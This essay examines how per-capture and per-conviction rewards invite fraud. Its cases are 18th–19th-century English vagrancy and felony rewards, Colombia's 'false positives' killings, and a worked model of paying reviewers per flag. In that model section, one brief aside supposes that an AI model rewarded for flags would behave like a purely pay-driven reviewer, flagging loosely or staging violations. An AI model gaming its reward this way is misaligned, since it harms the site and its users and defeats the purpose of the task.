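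The county's accounts give a rough check on these figures. Hitchcock reports that Middlesex was spending about £150 a year on apprehending vagrants in the early 1770s, and that by the middle of the decade it was committing an average of 531 a year to a house of correction. If the county had paid a ten-shilling reward for a fifth of those 531, it would have spent only £53. The £150 may also have covered constables' expenses, officers may have made many arrests that never led to a committal, or the true share may have been higher than a fifth in those years.

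Even if all £150 went on rewards, it would have paid for 300 captures at ten shillings each, in a county that included Westminster and much of London.

For the middle of the century, then, Rogers has much the stronger case. He is less convincing about the years after 1790, when, as he admits, a campaign against vagrancy allowed some officers to exploit the rewards and encouraged professional vagrant-catchers. He says this was never widespread but gives no figures, and the returns he uses to show that arrests cost little date from 1787, before the campaign began. The Webbs relied mostly on testimony from 1815 and later, and the bribery report also belongs to that decade, so the two sides are partly describing different periods.

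There is reason to think that things really had got worse. In 1792 Parliament set up seven police offices in London, with constables whose salary was so low that magistrates treated it as a retaining fee. L. B. Allen, a magistrate at one of the offices, defended the arrangement in 1821, writing that "Nothing is well done that is not paid for specifically". Radzinowicz shows that officers could charge for many things, and some parishes even gave beadles a fee for taking up the drunk and disorderly. Men who lived on such fees would have known how much a vagrant would bring them. They would also have known that an army deserter brought twenty shillings, and that by 1819 a day as a witness at the assizes paid half a guinea, with little risk of a fight in the street.

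### Eighteen officers and twenty-three vagrants

Members of parliament complained at least as loudly that officers made too few arrests. In Harbord's example, St George, Hanover Square, the parish officers made 23 captures in the year, a little over one each, while the Mendicity Society's men made 273, about 45 each. Even if all 23 captures had earned the full ten shillings, each parish officer would have made only 12s. 9d. that year, so if they were running a trade in vagrants, it earned them very little.

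Not everyone agreed that London's officers were idle. Hansard records a member telling the Commons in July 1815 that the beadles and parish officers had done their duty with "commendable activity", but that arrests merely moved the beggars out to places like Richmond and Egham. The founders of the Mendicity Society took Harbord's view. They hired their own constables in 1818 because the existing police showed no interest in begging, and by 1830 these constables had accounted for a third of all the vagrants committed by the London police offices since 1818. Roberts adds that the regular officers' interest fell further after they lost the reward in 1824. This claim comes from the Society's own 1825 report, and the Society liked to point out that it was needed. If the claim is true, the reward had had some effect on the officers.

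Convictions give some idea of how many of the Society's arrests were good ones. According to MacKay's *The Mendicity Society and Its Clients*, the Society's constables arrested more than 9,500 people in its first fourteen years, and magistrates convicted 4,800 of them, or about half. If half of the 273 captures in St George's had also ended in conviction, that would be about 137 convictions, six times the parish officers' entire catch. So the parish officers were probably missing many people whom a magistrate would have convicted.

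The other half were not all mistakes. The Society took the people it arrested to its office in Red Lion Square and handed over to the magistrates only those it thought were professional beggars. But it was not very reliable at judging who was genuine. In 1819 it classed 54 per cent of its applicants as unworthy, half of them only because they did not come back for the investigation. MacKay suggests that many stayed away because a visitor who questioned their landlord and the local shopkeepers would have ruined their credit.

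The Society's constables could also be brutal. In 1825 several of them tried to arrest a couple for begging and beat the man on the head with sticks while he was holding a child. When a gentleman rode up and tried to stop them, they threatened to arrest him for vagrancy too. The magistrate threw out the charge against the beggar, and a court later convicted one of the constables of assault.

MacKay gives neither a wage nor a rate per arrest for the Society's constables. The statutory reward was open to private persons, so the constables could presumably have applied for it too. If they did, both sets of officers in St George's had the same reward on offer, and it can't explain why the Society's men caught so many more. If they lived on a wage alone, they caught far more than the men who had a reward. Harbord's figures would support paying per arrest only if the Society added its own bonus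 for each one.

According to MacKay, the Society at first paid its visitors, the investigators who went to applicants' homes and decided whether they deserved help, a salary of £100 a year. By 1825 it was beginning to pay them two shillings a case instead, so a visitor had to investigate about nineteen cases a week to earn as much as before. That year an anonymous pamphleteer who clearly knew the office from the inside attacked the Society. The pamphleteer said that visitors on the new terms investigated nearly twice as many cases a week as those on a salary, and reported twice as many people as worthless.

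Cases and rejections rose by nearly the same proportion, so the rejection rate would have changed little. If a salaried visitor looked at ten cases and rejected five, a visitor who looked at twenty and rejected ten was rejecting the same proportion. The fee was the same whatever the visitor decided, so the obvious danger was haste. Piece pay may also have slightly encouraged rejection, because the Society's rules required only one reference to find a person's character bad but two to find it good. The pamphlet was hostile and its figures are loose ("nearly twice" against "twice"), so we can't tell from it whether any visitors rejected people for that reason. It does suggest that piece pay made the visitors much faster, but it doesn't show whether the extra decisions were as good as the old ones. The Society never answered the charge.

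### Why removals rose

The largest numbers in the debate are for removals. Thomas Davis, who had the Middlesex contract in the early nineteenth century, reported that he passed 540 vagrants in 1807–08, 1,014 in 1811–12 and 6,689 in 1819–20. Constables hunting for rewards are one possible explanation for this twelvefold increase, but the figures alone do not establish it.

The first year makes the rise look steeper than it was. Rogers gives averages of 1,042 removals a year for 1807–14 and 4,435 for 1814–20, roughly a fourfold increase. The reward had stayed at five and ten shillings since 1744, so it cannot by itself explain a sudden jump in the 1810s.

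Many other things did change. The war with France ended in 1815, and the army and navy discharged large numbers of men into a city with too little work. Roberts also points to migration from the countryside, where labour was in surplus, and to London's heavy dependence on seasonal and casual jobs. Spending on poor relief in London and Middlesex rose from £199,500 in 1787 to £625,300 by the 1820s, which gave parishes more reason to have paupers treated as vagrants at the county's expense. Conant described in 1815 how overseers sent strangers "from post to pillar" for two or three days before they got any relief. A hungry person might well beg while waiting, and so become liable to arrest.

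Removals are also a poor measure of arrests, because the contractor carted people who had asked for a pass and others whom constables had caught in distant counties and sent home through Middlesex. An earlier surge shows how far removals could rise for reasons unconnected with the reward. Hitchcock prints the contractor's figures for the 1780s by place of origin. Removals from the two Middlesex houses of correction rose about 12 per cent, from 1,136 in the year from October 1782 to 1,272 in the year from October 1784, while removals from the City of London rose from 754 to 2,231.

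The same statute offered the same rewards on both sides of the boundary, but the City had changed its policy. Its magistrates had run out of prison space, so they had largely stopped whipping or locking up vagrants before sending them on. They also handed out passes so readily that people came to ask for them. Some constables may well have profited from the extra business, then and after 1815, but the contractor's lists, which record where each vagrant was going, don't show whether anyone collected ten shillings for him.

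## Two better-documented rewards: English felony convictions and Colombian combat kills

The Treasury kept much fuller records of its rewards for convicting robbers and burglars than Middlesex seems to have kept of its payments for vagrants. Clayton and Shoemaker (2022), in *Blood Money and the Bloody Code*, matched the Treasury's payments to the trials that led to them. Economists have studied a more recent and far deadlier case in Colombia, where the army rewarded soldiers for killing guerrillas, and some soldiers murdered civilians and reported them as guerrillas. In both cases the reward was stronger at some times or places than at others, so researchers could compare how people behaved under stronger and weaker rewards.

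### Forty pounds for a highway robber

In 1692 Parliament offered £40 to anyone who caught a highway robber and prosecuted him to conviction. It gave nearly the same reason as in the vagrancy Act of 1662, a lack of "due and sufficient encouragement". Over the next fifty years it extended these rewards to cover coiners, burglars, housebreakers and convicts who returned early from transportation, and added £10 for sheep and cattle thieves. From 1720 the Crown offered a further £100 for street robbers in London and within five miles of it, so a single conviction there could bring £140. The £100 offer lapsed three times and ended for good in June 1752.

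An artisan's family spent about £40 a year, but few people got that much from one case, because judges divided each reward among everyone who had helped. In 118 London awards, the median number of recipients was seven, and the median share was £3 15s. of a £40 reward and £8 of a £100 reward.

In 1730, for example, the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, convicted Richard Smith of robbing Thomas Dickenson, and ten men shared the £140 reward. A constable who had recovered the stolen goods and arrested two other suspects, whom the jury acquitted, got £50. An accomplice who gave evidence against Smith got £30 and escaped prosecution. Dickenson, who had been badly hurt in the robbery, got £12. The Treasury wanted judges to make these divisions in public to prevent corruption, but busy judges often just signed a list that the clerk had taken from the prosecutors' own agreement.

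Clayton and Shoemaker used Treasury warrant books, sheriffs' claims for repayment and the certificates that recipients signed. Their sample covers 2,251 rewards and 588 people who had a share in one. Most of the sample comes from 1727–31, 1748–52 and 1780–84, which they chose as times of "crime waves", so it shows the system at its busiest.

The Treasury almost always paid the £40 reward when a robber, burglar or housebreaker was convicted. At the Old Bailey it paid for 557 of 588 convicts, or 94.7 per cent, and the records of some other payments may be missing. In six south-western counties the figure was 97.7 per cent. By contrast, captors of vagrants in Middlesex got a reward for about one arrest in five.

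However, the reward required a full conviction, meaning that the jury found the defendant guilty of the offence as charged, which for robbery or burglary carried a death sentence. Jurors who wanted to spare a man could convict him of a lesser offence, for instance by finding that a burglar had not forced his way in, and then nobody was paid.

### More trials and harsher verdicts

The £100 reward is the best test because it was offered only at certain times, while the £40 reward stayed in place throughout. Between 1715 and 1756, the Old Bailey tried an average of 5.0 people for highway robbery per session when the £100 reward was on offer and 2.97 when it was not.

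This does not prove that the money made the difference. The government issued these proclamations when it thought robbery was rising, and more robbery would have led to more trials anyway. The short lapse from August 1727 to February 1728 is less open to this objection, because the offer may have lapsed due to George I's death that June rather than because robbery had fallen. Trials fell from 3.97 per session to 2.4 during the lapse, then rose to 4.98 once the offer returned. But the figure for the lapse is based on only twelve defendants.

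The highest rate in the series came during a lapse in the £100 reward. In the second half of 1750, when London was in a panic about discharged soldiers, the court tried 11.25 alleged highway robbers per session. London Lives reports a similar jump at the end of an earlier war, when robbery indictments rose by 73 per cent between 1712 and 1714, years before anyone offered the £100. So the reward probably did bring more cases to court, but its effect may well have been smaller than the averages suggest.

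Nobody knows how many robberies there were, so the extra trials could have two explanations. Victims often let robbers go, because prosecuting took time and money and could get someone hanged. The reward may have persuaded more of them to prosecute the right man, which would have raised recall, or it may have encouraged people to accuse the wrong man, which would have lowered precision. Clayton and Shoemaker mostly favour the first explanation, which would mean the reward did what Parliament wanted.

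Some prosecutors may also have relabelled ordinary thefts as highway robberies by exaggerating the violence. According to UK Parliament records of a July 1817 debate, a Mr Butterworth knew of police officers who had hired a lawyer to prosecute people over a street squabble in order to get £80, presumably two rewards of £40.

The verdicts show a clearer pattern. These are the Old Bailey's figures for 1720–90:

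| Offence | Reward? | Guilty as charged | Guilty of a lesser offence | All guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway robbery | Yes | 42.9% | 12.1% | 55.0% |
| Burglary | Yes | 28.8% | 32.4% | 61.2% |
| Housebreaking | Yes | 22.6% | 44.5% | 67.1% |
| Pickpocketing | No | 9.8% | 40.6% | 50.4% |
| Shoplifting | No | 10.4% | 63.9% | 74.3% |

When there was a reward, juries were much more likely to convict on the full charge, though they did not convict more often overall. Clayton and Shoemaker think prosecutors and witnesses pushed harder for the verdict that earned the reward. John Townshend, a Bow Street officer, told a parliamentary committee in 1816 that officers often had the power "to turn the scale, when the beam is level".

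The seriousness of the crimes must explain part of the gap, though. A juror would more readily hang a man for robbery with a pistol than for picking a pocket. In the south-western counties, the £40 reward applied but the extra £100 never did. Between 1748 and 1752, juries there convicted burglars and housebreakers on the full charge about as rarely as they did pickpockets and shoplifters, despite the reward. They convicted highway robbers on the full charge in 52.3 per cent of cases, compared with 52.8 per cent in London in 1720–51, when the extra £100 was usually available. So the £100 may have brought more robbers to trial, but there is little sign that it changed the verdicts.

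Jurors also knew about the money, and it could make them distrust a witness. In a housebreaking case in the 1780s the defence lawyer William Garrow asked a thief-taker, "What is the price of the blood of these men?", and the jury acquitted. Critics complained in 1752, and again before the rewards were abolished, that paying them made juries unwilling to convict. The prospect of gaining £4 could therefore make even an honest witness less useful to the prosecution.

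### Staged robberies

Thief-takers, private men who traced thieves and returned stolen goods for a fee, made the rewards notorious. Jonathan Wild, the most famous of them, ran an office for lost property and had as many as 150 thieves prosecuted between 1714 and 1724. By the early 1720s he was also staging crimes and getting innocent men convicted for the reward. He was executed in 1725. A gang led by Stephen McDaniel caused another scandal in 1754 by doing the same. One of its members, John Berry, had been tracking down robbery suspects since at least 1733, so the same man could do both detective work and fraud.

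The courts sometimes caught such people out. John Waller accused a series of innocent men of highway robbery between 1730 and 1732. Juries acquitted several, and the judges doubted his evidence enough to get reprieves for all but one of those convicted.

Clayton and Shoemaker argue that historians have paid too much attention to these scandals and have missed the larger effects on prosecutions, verdicts and policing. Most people who shared in the rewards were not professionals. Of 485 recipients in 1728–33, 91.5 per cent appear at only one session of the court, and four-fifths of those whose role is known were victims or ordinary witnesses.

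That changed somewhat after 1749, when the magistrate Henry Fielding set up the Bow Street runners, a small group of thief-takers who relied on rewards for much of their income. In the surviving City of London lists for 1749–51, runners and other thief-takers were only 12 of the 74 recipients, but they shared in 5 of the 11 rewards.

The paper also reports little evidence of widespread corruption apart from the Wild and McDaniel affairs. This claim is harder to judge because, as the paper partly concedes, a successful fraud looks just like an honest conviction in the records. The historian Ruth Paley thinks that corruption was endemic. The number of one-time recipients shows that few people could have lived off the rewards, but not how many recipients told the truth. Still, a staged robbery was much harder to arrange than one constable's oath that a stranger had been begging, because it needed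 a false victim, usually some false witnesses, and a jury that believed them all.

### The conspiracies of 1816–17 and abolition

The rewards still cost over £12,000 a year in 1811–16. In July 1817 a Mr Bennet presented the report of the committee on the London police to the Commons. He said that all the witnesses who discussed the rewards wanted them abolished, and that in the past year there had been three trials for conspiracies to get people convicted for the money.

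Bennet also said that officers "had made a practice of swearing persons to be vagrants" for ten shillings each. The money was so easy that some wondered whether this was better than catching felons. The extract that Chetwynd read out in 1821 also reports staged captures of vagrants, though both accounts probably come from the same committee.

It is also hard to reconcile with the earlier average of two shillings a vagrant. Suppose an officer expected the median £3 15s. if a robber was convicted on the full charge, which happened in about 43 per cent of cases. The average case would then be worth roughly 30 shillings to him, as much as fifteen vagrants, or three if the justices always paid the full ten shillings. Either the officers were exaggerating or London justices were paying for vagrants much more freely by 1817 than in the mid-eighteenth century.

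Parliament abolished the conviction rewards in 1818. Clayton and Shoemaker compare the ten years on either side and find that robbery, burglary and housebreaking fell from 10.5 to 6.8 per cent of all Old Bailey trials, which they take as a sign that prosecutors had lost an incentive. But the number of these trials rose slightly, and people went on prosecuting robbers without the £40 reward. The share fell because the court's total business grew by more than half. The growth after the Napoleonic wars may have been mostly in petty theft, for reasons unrelated to rewards.

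### Colombia's "false positives"

Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in 2002, after promising to defeat the guerrillas who had been fighting the state for decades. Under his government the army judged its units largely by how many guerrillas they killed. Soldiers abducted civilians or lured them to remote places, shot them, put weapons on the bodies and reported them as killed in combat. They often chose people whom few would miss, such as petty criminals, the homeless and the mentally ill. Some of the staging was careless. One victim, for example, had his boots on the wrong feet. Colombians call these killings "false positives".

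Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, describe the rewards soldiers could receive. A secret order of November 2005, Directive 29, offered cash for killing or capturing guerrillas. The money was meant for civilian informants, but the order did not exclude soldiers, and some collected it. The army could claim any number of rewards for low-ranking guerrillas, did not need a superior to approve the operation first, and could afterwards produce the intelligence that justified a killing. Informal rewards mattered at least as much. One soldier said a killing earned his unit 15 days' leave, and that soldiers tried to earn it before the holidays. Officers could win medals, training courses and promotion.

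The economists begin with a simple model. An officer can put effort into fighting guerrillas or into killing civilians and disguising them, and his superiors reward him for the apparent total. Let *s* be the strength of the reward, *π* how much the officer cares about his record, and *c* how costly the second kind of effort is to him. Let *α* be the extent to which he can pass off dead civilians as guerrillas, from 0 where local courts investigate properly to 1 where they don't investigate at all. In the simplest version, where neither kind of effort makes the other harder, the effort he puts into killing civilians is

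*π* × *s* × *α* / *c*

Doubling the reward therefore doubles this effort, and halving *α* halves it. But a stronger reward also makes him fight real guerrillas harder, and more fighting may kill more civilians by accident. So a rise in civilian deaths does not by itself show that soldiers were murdering people for the reward.

To separate the two, the study compares 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010, using records of killings that CINEP, a Jesuit organisation, compiled from the press and from local sources such as priests. It first compares brigades led by colonels with brigades led by generals. The army had grown so fast that it ran short of generals, so colonels led some brigades. They had a strong reason to want impressive figures, because promotion to general is the hardest step in an officer's career. The study also compares places with better and worse courts, measured by the share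 of complaints against public officials in 1995–99 that concerned the judiciary. If the civilian deaths were accidents, they should rise with real fighting. If soldiers were murdering civilians and disguising them as guerrillas, places with weaker courts should have more false positives but not more real guerrillas killed.

The results fit deliberate murder much better than accidental killing. While the incentives were in force, from 2003 to 2008, false positives rose more where courts were weak (0.159 on a logarithmic scale, standard error 0.039). The estimate for real guerrillas killed was slightly negative and could easily be zero. False positives also rose more under colonels, but by less (0.032, standard error 0.016).

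The national averages changed far more than these comparisons might suggest. Cases of false positives rose from 0.010 per municipality a year before 2003 to 0.132 in 2003–08, then fell to 0.007. The same data give a rough estimate of the precision of the army's reported kills, meaning the share of the people killed who were real guerrillas or paramilitaries. It was about 98 per cent before 2003 and 81 per cent in 2003–08. The true figure for 2003–08 was probably lower, because CINEP's count of false positives is cautious.

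### How much the courts mattered

Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that there would have been about 10 per cent fewer cases if every municipality had matched the best courts in their data, and about 7 per cent fewer if generals had led every brigade. Both effects are far too small to explain a thirteenfold rise. The researchers suggest that removing the incentives altogether might have reduced cases much more, though their method cannot measure that.

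The study does not show that checks hardly matter, because it compares Colombian courts only with each other, and even the best of them may have been a poor check. A United Nations investigator cited an estimate that up to 98.5 per cent of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished. A low share of complaints about judges is also only a rough sign of a good court.

One brigade shows how much a determined superior could reduce reported kills. When General Jorge Arturo Salgado took over the brigade, he investigated the suspicious number of kills and dismissed a colonel under its command, who later confessed to 57 false positives and said that officers who missed their quota of kills were forced out. Reported kills then fell from 181 a year to 60. This is a single case, and the fighting may have changed too, but a fall of two-thirds is much larger than any of the court estimates.

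The authors caution that their estimates do not prove cause. The finding about colonels is the weaker one: it loses statistical significance without the control variables, and colonels commanded almost no brigades in 2003 and 2004. They also find that courts got worse in places with more colonels, perhaps because officers interfered, but in some versions of the analysis those courts were already on a different path in 2002. Guerrilla attacks did not fall faster where the incentives were strongest.

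### The official count

The number of known victims is still rising. The Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP) is the tribunal that judges crimes committed in the conflict. El País' *JEP advierte que habría 21.000 casos adicionales de falsos positivos* (2026) reports that the tribunal raised its total from 6,402 in 2021 to 7,837 in April 2026, and warned of perhaps 21,000 more cases with unidentified victims. In November it added another 124 people, according to El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026). The new total of 7,961 covers 1990 to 2016.

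The tribunal has established the circumstances of a smaller number of deaths, 2,702 between 2002 and 2008, with a peak of 856 in 2007. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026) reports these figures and the November decision, which named ten retired generals as among those most responsible. Seven have been asked to acknowledge responsibility. The other three had already refused, and their cases have gone to prosecutors. According to the tribunal, an unofficial policy had made combat kills the main measure of success.

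This affects how to read the study's comparison of colonels and generals. Generals may have had less to gain from kills in their own brigades, but the tribunal holds that some generals higher in the chain of command helped the practice spread.

Directive 29 can't have started the killings, because 625 of the 2,702 deaths happened in 2002–04, before it existed. The tribunal traces these early killings to pressure for results, collusion with paramilitaries and a habit of treating some civilians as guerrilla supporters. The yearly average then rose from about 208 in 2002–04 to 519 in 2005–08. The Colombian Commission of Jurists, quoted in Sur's *Más allá de sus contradicciones la JEP avanza en lograr justicia*, blames the directive and older army orders, and says the tribunal itself has recognised how much they increased the murders.

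### Comparing the three rewards

| | Vagrants, 1744–1824 | Felons, 1692–1818 | Guerrillas, 2003–08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5s. or 10s. | £40, and at times £100 more in London, usually shared | Cash, leave, medals, promotion |
| Payment | Up to the justice; about one arrest in five | Nearly automatic after full conviction | Loose rules, no limit for low-ranking guerrillas |
| Check | One justice | Grand jury, trial jury and judge | Mostly the army's own report |
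| Harm to the person caught | Prison, whipping, removal | Death sentence; in London about half were carried out | Death before any check |

The size of the reward is a poor guide to how much fraud there was. In Colombia, a few days' leave was apparently enough to induce fraud. The £40 reward was eighty times the most anyone could get for a vagrant, and it led to some terrible frauds. But a captor had to convince two juries to collect it, whereas the officers Bennet described only had to swear an oath for their ten shillings.

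Automatic payment seems most dangerous when the check on claims is also weak. A justice could refuse the reward, which gave him a second chance to discourage a constable he distrusted. An Old Bailey judge could not refuse it after a full conviction, but by then a jury had heard the evidence, whereas the Colombian army had neither safeguard.

The harm to the person caught also affects how well false reports are checked. A man on trial for his life had strong reason to fight the charge, and jurors had reason to hesitate. A vagrant facing a week in prison and free transport home had much less reason to argue. In Colombia, the killing removed the person best able to say that the report was false.

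These three cases can't show how often rewards lead to fraud, because people remember them for their scandals. Acemoglu and colleagues mention similar abuses in Vietnam, Guatemala and the Philippines, but they also cite studies in which stronger incentives improved the work of public servants in poor countries, generally where the work was also monitored in some other way. Comparisons within each case give better evidence of whether rewards cause fraud, but there is hardly any such evidence for vagrants.

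Even in Colombia it is unclear which remedy worked. In 2008 the press reported that soldiers had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá. The government then changed the reward rules, dismissed senior officers and set up a special unit of prosecutors at about the same time. False positives almost stopped, but the figures don't show how much of the drop came from ending the rewards and how much from fear of getting caught.

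## What different pay rules lead a reviewer to do

The Colombian government changed several things at once in 2008. With an invented example it is easier to change one rule and leave the rest alone. The example here assumes that reviewers care only about their pay. Most people care about other things too, so it shows which way a pay rule pushes a reviewer, but not how far the reviewer moves. (The assumption may fit an AI model better, if its training consists of rewarding it for flags.)

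### Ten cents a flag

Suppose a website has 10,000 posts to review and 100 of them break its rules, so the base rate is 1 per cent. A careful reviewer flags 80 of the bad posts, so her recall is 80 per cent. She misjudges only one good post in a hundred, but there are 9,900 good posts, so she also flags 99 of those. Only 80 of her 179 flags are correct, which makes her precision about 45 per cent.

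A loose reviewer flags anything that looks slightly odd. He flags 95 of the bad posts and 1,980 good ones, so his precision is under 5 per cent.

At 10 cents a flag, the careful reviewer earns $17.90 and the loose reviewer earns $207.50. Someone who flagged all 10,000 posts without opening any would earn $1,000. At five seconds a post, the careful reviewer needs almost 14 hours for the batch and makes about $1.29 an hour, so a real site would have to pay more per flag or add a wage. Paying more per flag would not help her catch up, because the loose reviewer earns more than eleven times as much as she does at any price per flag.

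Some sites might prefer him. He finds 15 more violations than she does, and if those were bomb threats, a site might accept 1,881 more wrong flags to catch them, but it probably would not for spam. The reward pushes reviewers towards loose flagging whether the violations are bomb threats or spam.

### Paying only for upheld flags

An obvious fix is to check every flag and pay only for the ones the checker upholds. If the checker never makes a mistake, the careful reviewer earns $8.00 and the loose one $9.50. The gap has nearly closed, but flagging everything still pays best, at $10.00, because the reviewer loses nothing when a flag is rejected. Rejected flags do make more work for the site. The checker has to open 2,075 posts for the loose reviewer and only 179 for the careful one, or about 126 extra checks for each extra violation found.

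A checker with that many posts to review may well start approving flags without checking them properly. Suppose the checker upholds every correct flag and mistakenly upholds one wrong flag in ten. The careful reviewer's pay then rises to $8.99 and the loose reviewer's to $29.30, about two-thirds of which comes from the checker's mistakes.

Captors of vagrants worked under a rule like this one. If a justice refused the reward, the captor lost only his trouble.

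### Charging for rejected flags

The site could also charge reviewers for mistakes. Let *b* be the reward for an upheld flag, *L* the charge for a rejected one, and *p* the chance that a particular flag is right. If the check is accurate, the flag earns on average

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

and this is more than zero only if

*p* > *L* / (*b* + *L*).

If a reviewer earns 10 cents for each correct flag and loses 5 cents for each wrong one, they can expect to gain from a flag only when they think it has more than a one in three chance of being right. A 10-cent charge for wrong flags raises that threshold to one in two.

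The site can use the formula to pass its priorities on to the reviewer. If it thinks missing a violation is twice as bad as flagging a good post, it should want a flag whenever the chance of a violation is above one in three. It can get this by setting the charge at half the reward.

This table gives average earnings for the whole batch. A "careless" check is one that upholds a tenth of the wrong flags.

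| Pay rule | Careful reviewer | Loose reviewer | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10c for every flag | $17.90 | $207.50 | $1,000.00 |
| 10c if upheld, accurate check | $8.00 | $9.50 | $10.00 |
| 10c if upheld, careless check | $8.99 | $29.30 | $109.00 |
| Same, plus 1c charge, accurate check | $7.01 | −$10.30 | −$89.00 |
| Same, plus 1c charge, careless check | $8.10 | $11.48 | $19.90 |
| Same, plus 5c charge, careless check | $4.54 | −$59.80 | −$336.50 |

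If the check is accurate, a charge of one cent per rejected flag is enough to ruin the loose reviewer, because he makes so many mistakes. With a careless check, one cent is too little and he comes out ahead again. A flag that is certainly wrong then earns 10 cents one time in ten and loses the charge the other nine times, so the charge must exceed about 1.1 cents to deter it. A site that doesn't know how careless its checkers are can't be sure its charge is high enough.

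### Checking one flag in ten

Checking every flag is expensive, so the site might check a random share *q* of them and pay for the rest unseen. A worthless flag now earns *b* whenever nobody checks it. To deter it, the site needs

*L* > *b* × (1 − *q*) / *q*.

If the site checks one flag in ten, the charge must be more than nine times the reward, or 90 cents, to deter flags that are certain to be wrong. If it checks one in a hundred, the charge must be more than $9.90. With one flag in ten checked and a charge of 91 cents, a flag with a one in twenty chance of being right would still make the reviewer money on average.

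The charge has to be $1.40 to discourage flags with less than a one in three chance of being right, as the 5-cent charge did when the site checked every flag. The careful reviewer's average earnings are the same under both systems, $3.05 for her 179 flags, but under this one her earnings depend on how many of her wrong flags the site checks. On average it checks about ten of the 99. If it checks twelve or more, which would happen in more than a quarter of batches, she ends up owing the site money. The site may find that debt hard to collect, and in practice it can probably charge reviewers only what it already owes them.

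She can protect herself by flagging less. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure of each of 60 flags, of which 54 are right, and the other 119 are guesses, of which 26 are right. Each guess has about a one in five chance of being right, so the guesses lose money on average. Dropping them raises her average earnings from $3.05 to $5.10 and makes her very unlikely to end up in debt. Her precision doubles to 90 per cent, but her recall falls from 80 to 54 per cent.

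That may be what the site wants if it chose the one-in-three threshold on purpose. But a reviewer who hates losing money, or who underrates her own judgment, will drop good flags too, and checking the flags she submits won't reveal the ones she dropped.

### Violations made to order

A reviewer can avoid the charge altogether by opening a second account, posting something that plainly breaks the rules, and flagging it. The checker upholds the flag because the post is a violation. In the formula *p* is 1, so the reviewer collects the full 10 cents however large the charge is and however many flags the site checks. A heavy charge makes staging more attractive by comparison, because it adds risk to honest flags but not to staged ones.

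Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, mention two frauds from when American authorities paid bounties for dead coyotes. Some people handed in a dog's ear and said it was a coyote's, which an inspector who could tell the two apart could have stopped. Others raised coyotes for the bounty. Those ears were genuine, so the inspector would have had to find out where the animals came from.

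Landes and Posner list four ways in which someone who is paid per conviction can increase his "catch". He can invent an offence, accuse an innocent person of a real one, or talk somebody into committing one. He can also watch a crime being planned and wait until the criminal has finished, because a finished crime brings a bigger reward. They doubt that private enforcers would commit such abuses more often than public ones. Framing an innocent person is usually unprofitable, they argue, because proving a false claim generally takes more effort than proving a true one. They concede in a footnote that this may not hold if the accused cannot afford a defence, as was the case for nearly every vagrant. They also point out that the histories of English rewards describe many of these abuses but give no systematic evidence of how often they happened.

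A captor who colludes with an offender has to share the reward. Garoupa and Klerman (2010), in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, show that the offender's share must make up for the punishment, so both can profit only if the reward is larger than the amount needed to compensate the offender. Their example is the vagrancy reward of 1744, which was ten shillings. They think less than "a few shillings" would have compensated a beggar for the discomfort of a few days in a house of correction. They quote Radzinowicz's judgment that collusion between vagrants and their captors "was common everywhere".

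That claim is much stronger than Chetwynd's evidence supports. Garoupa and Klerman also treat the ten-shilling reward as certain, but rewards in Middlesex averaged about two shillings an arrest, which would have left little or nothing to share.

Their remedy is to set the reward no higher than the offender's punishment. This would be hard to apply to a website. A person who posts spam from a throwaway account loses almost nothing when the site deletes it, so the reward would have to be almost nothing too.

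An offender may also claim the reward for himself. In an example from Landes and Posner, a thief steals $10 at a time, with a 1 per cent chance of being caught each time and a $1,000 penalty if he is. His expected penalty is therefore $10 a theft, which cancels his gain. But if he can turn himself in whenever the police get close, and collect the $1,000 penalty as the reward for his own capture, he loses only the $10 he must return. His expected penalty falls to 10 cents a theft. A ban on paying offenders would not help much, because he could get a friend to turn him in.

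### How large the reward should be

Economists came to these questions through an argument for rewards. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed letting private people and firms catch and prosecute offenders and keep the fine (*b* in the terms used above). An enforcer who lost the case would pay the defendant's legal costs (*L*).

Officers on a salary can be open to bribery. Suppose an offender faces a $1,000 fine, and the officer who catches him gains nothing by reporting him. Any bribe below $1,000 leaves them both better off. If the officer could keep the whole fine, he would have no reason to accept less than $1,000, so a bribe would save the offender nothing.

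Garoupa and Klerman find in English history that a reward encourages bribery when it is smaller than the punishment and collusion when it is larger. Informers who prosecuted minor offences usually got half the fine, so offenders could pay them off. Queen Elizabeth I and James I sometimes sold or granted one person the sole right to inform on an offence, and these monopolists were notorious for blackmail. James imprisoned one of them, Sir Stephen Proctor, in the Tower of London. Letting anyone inform provided more of a check, because an offender who had bribed one informer might still face another.

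Medieval judges found another way to discourage bribes, but it also seems to have discouraged victims from prosecuting. In the early thirteenth century, victims could prosecute many crimes themselves but received no reward, and about 40 per cent of those who prosecuted settled with the accused. Judges then began to send the dropped cases to a jury anyway. A settlement no longer protected the accused, so settlements became less common. But the number of these prosecutions also fell by more than half, apparently because victims had brought them mainly for the chance of a settlement.

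Landes and Posner's main objection to Becker and Stigler is that a reward equal to the fine would produce too much enforcement. Suppose an offence does $10 of harm. The state could deter it by catching every offender and fining each one $10. To spend much less on detectives, it could instead catch one in a hundred and fine that one $1,000. But if the state offers the $1,000 to anyone who catches an offender, people will spend up to $1,000 on catching each one, and they will catch far more than one in a hundred.

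Competition makes this worse, because no captor has a reason to care that his arrests deter offenders whom other captors could have caught. Landes and Posner compare it to fishing in a lake that nobody owns. In their model, a single firm with all the enforcement rights would hold back but still enforce too much. A reviewer with a site to herself would be in that firm's position. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* notes that enforcers paid per detection foresee that strong deterrence will reduce their income. If thorough reviewing scared off half the spammers, the careful reviewer's 80 upheld flags would fall to about 40.

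They don't conclude that public enforcement is better in practice, because they compare private enforcers with an ideal public agency, and real agencies fall short of that ideal. A smaller reward would reduce the excess but make bribery worthwhile again, so no single reward can prevent both.

Their point about overly broad rules, perhaps the most useful part of their argument, also applies whatever the size of the reward. They write that nearly every law forbids some things its makers did not mean to forbid, because more exact wording would leave loopholes. Public officers deal with this by ignoring some violations. Police ignore trivial traffic offences, and building inspectors ignore parts of the code that would stop all building if enforced. A private enforcer has no reason to ignore any violation that earns a reward.

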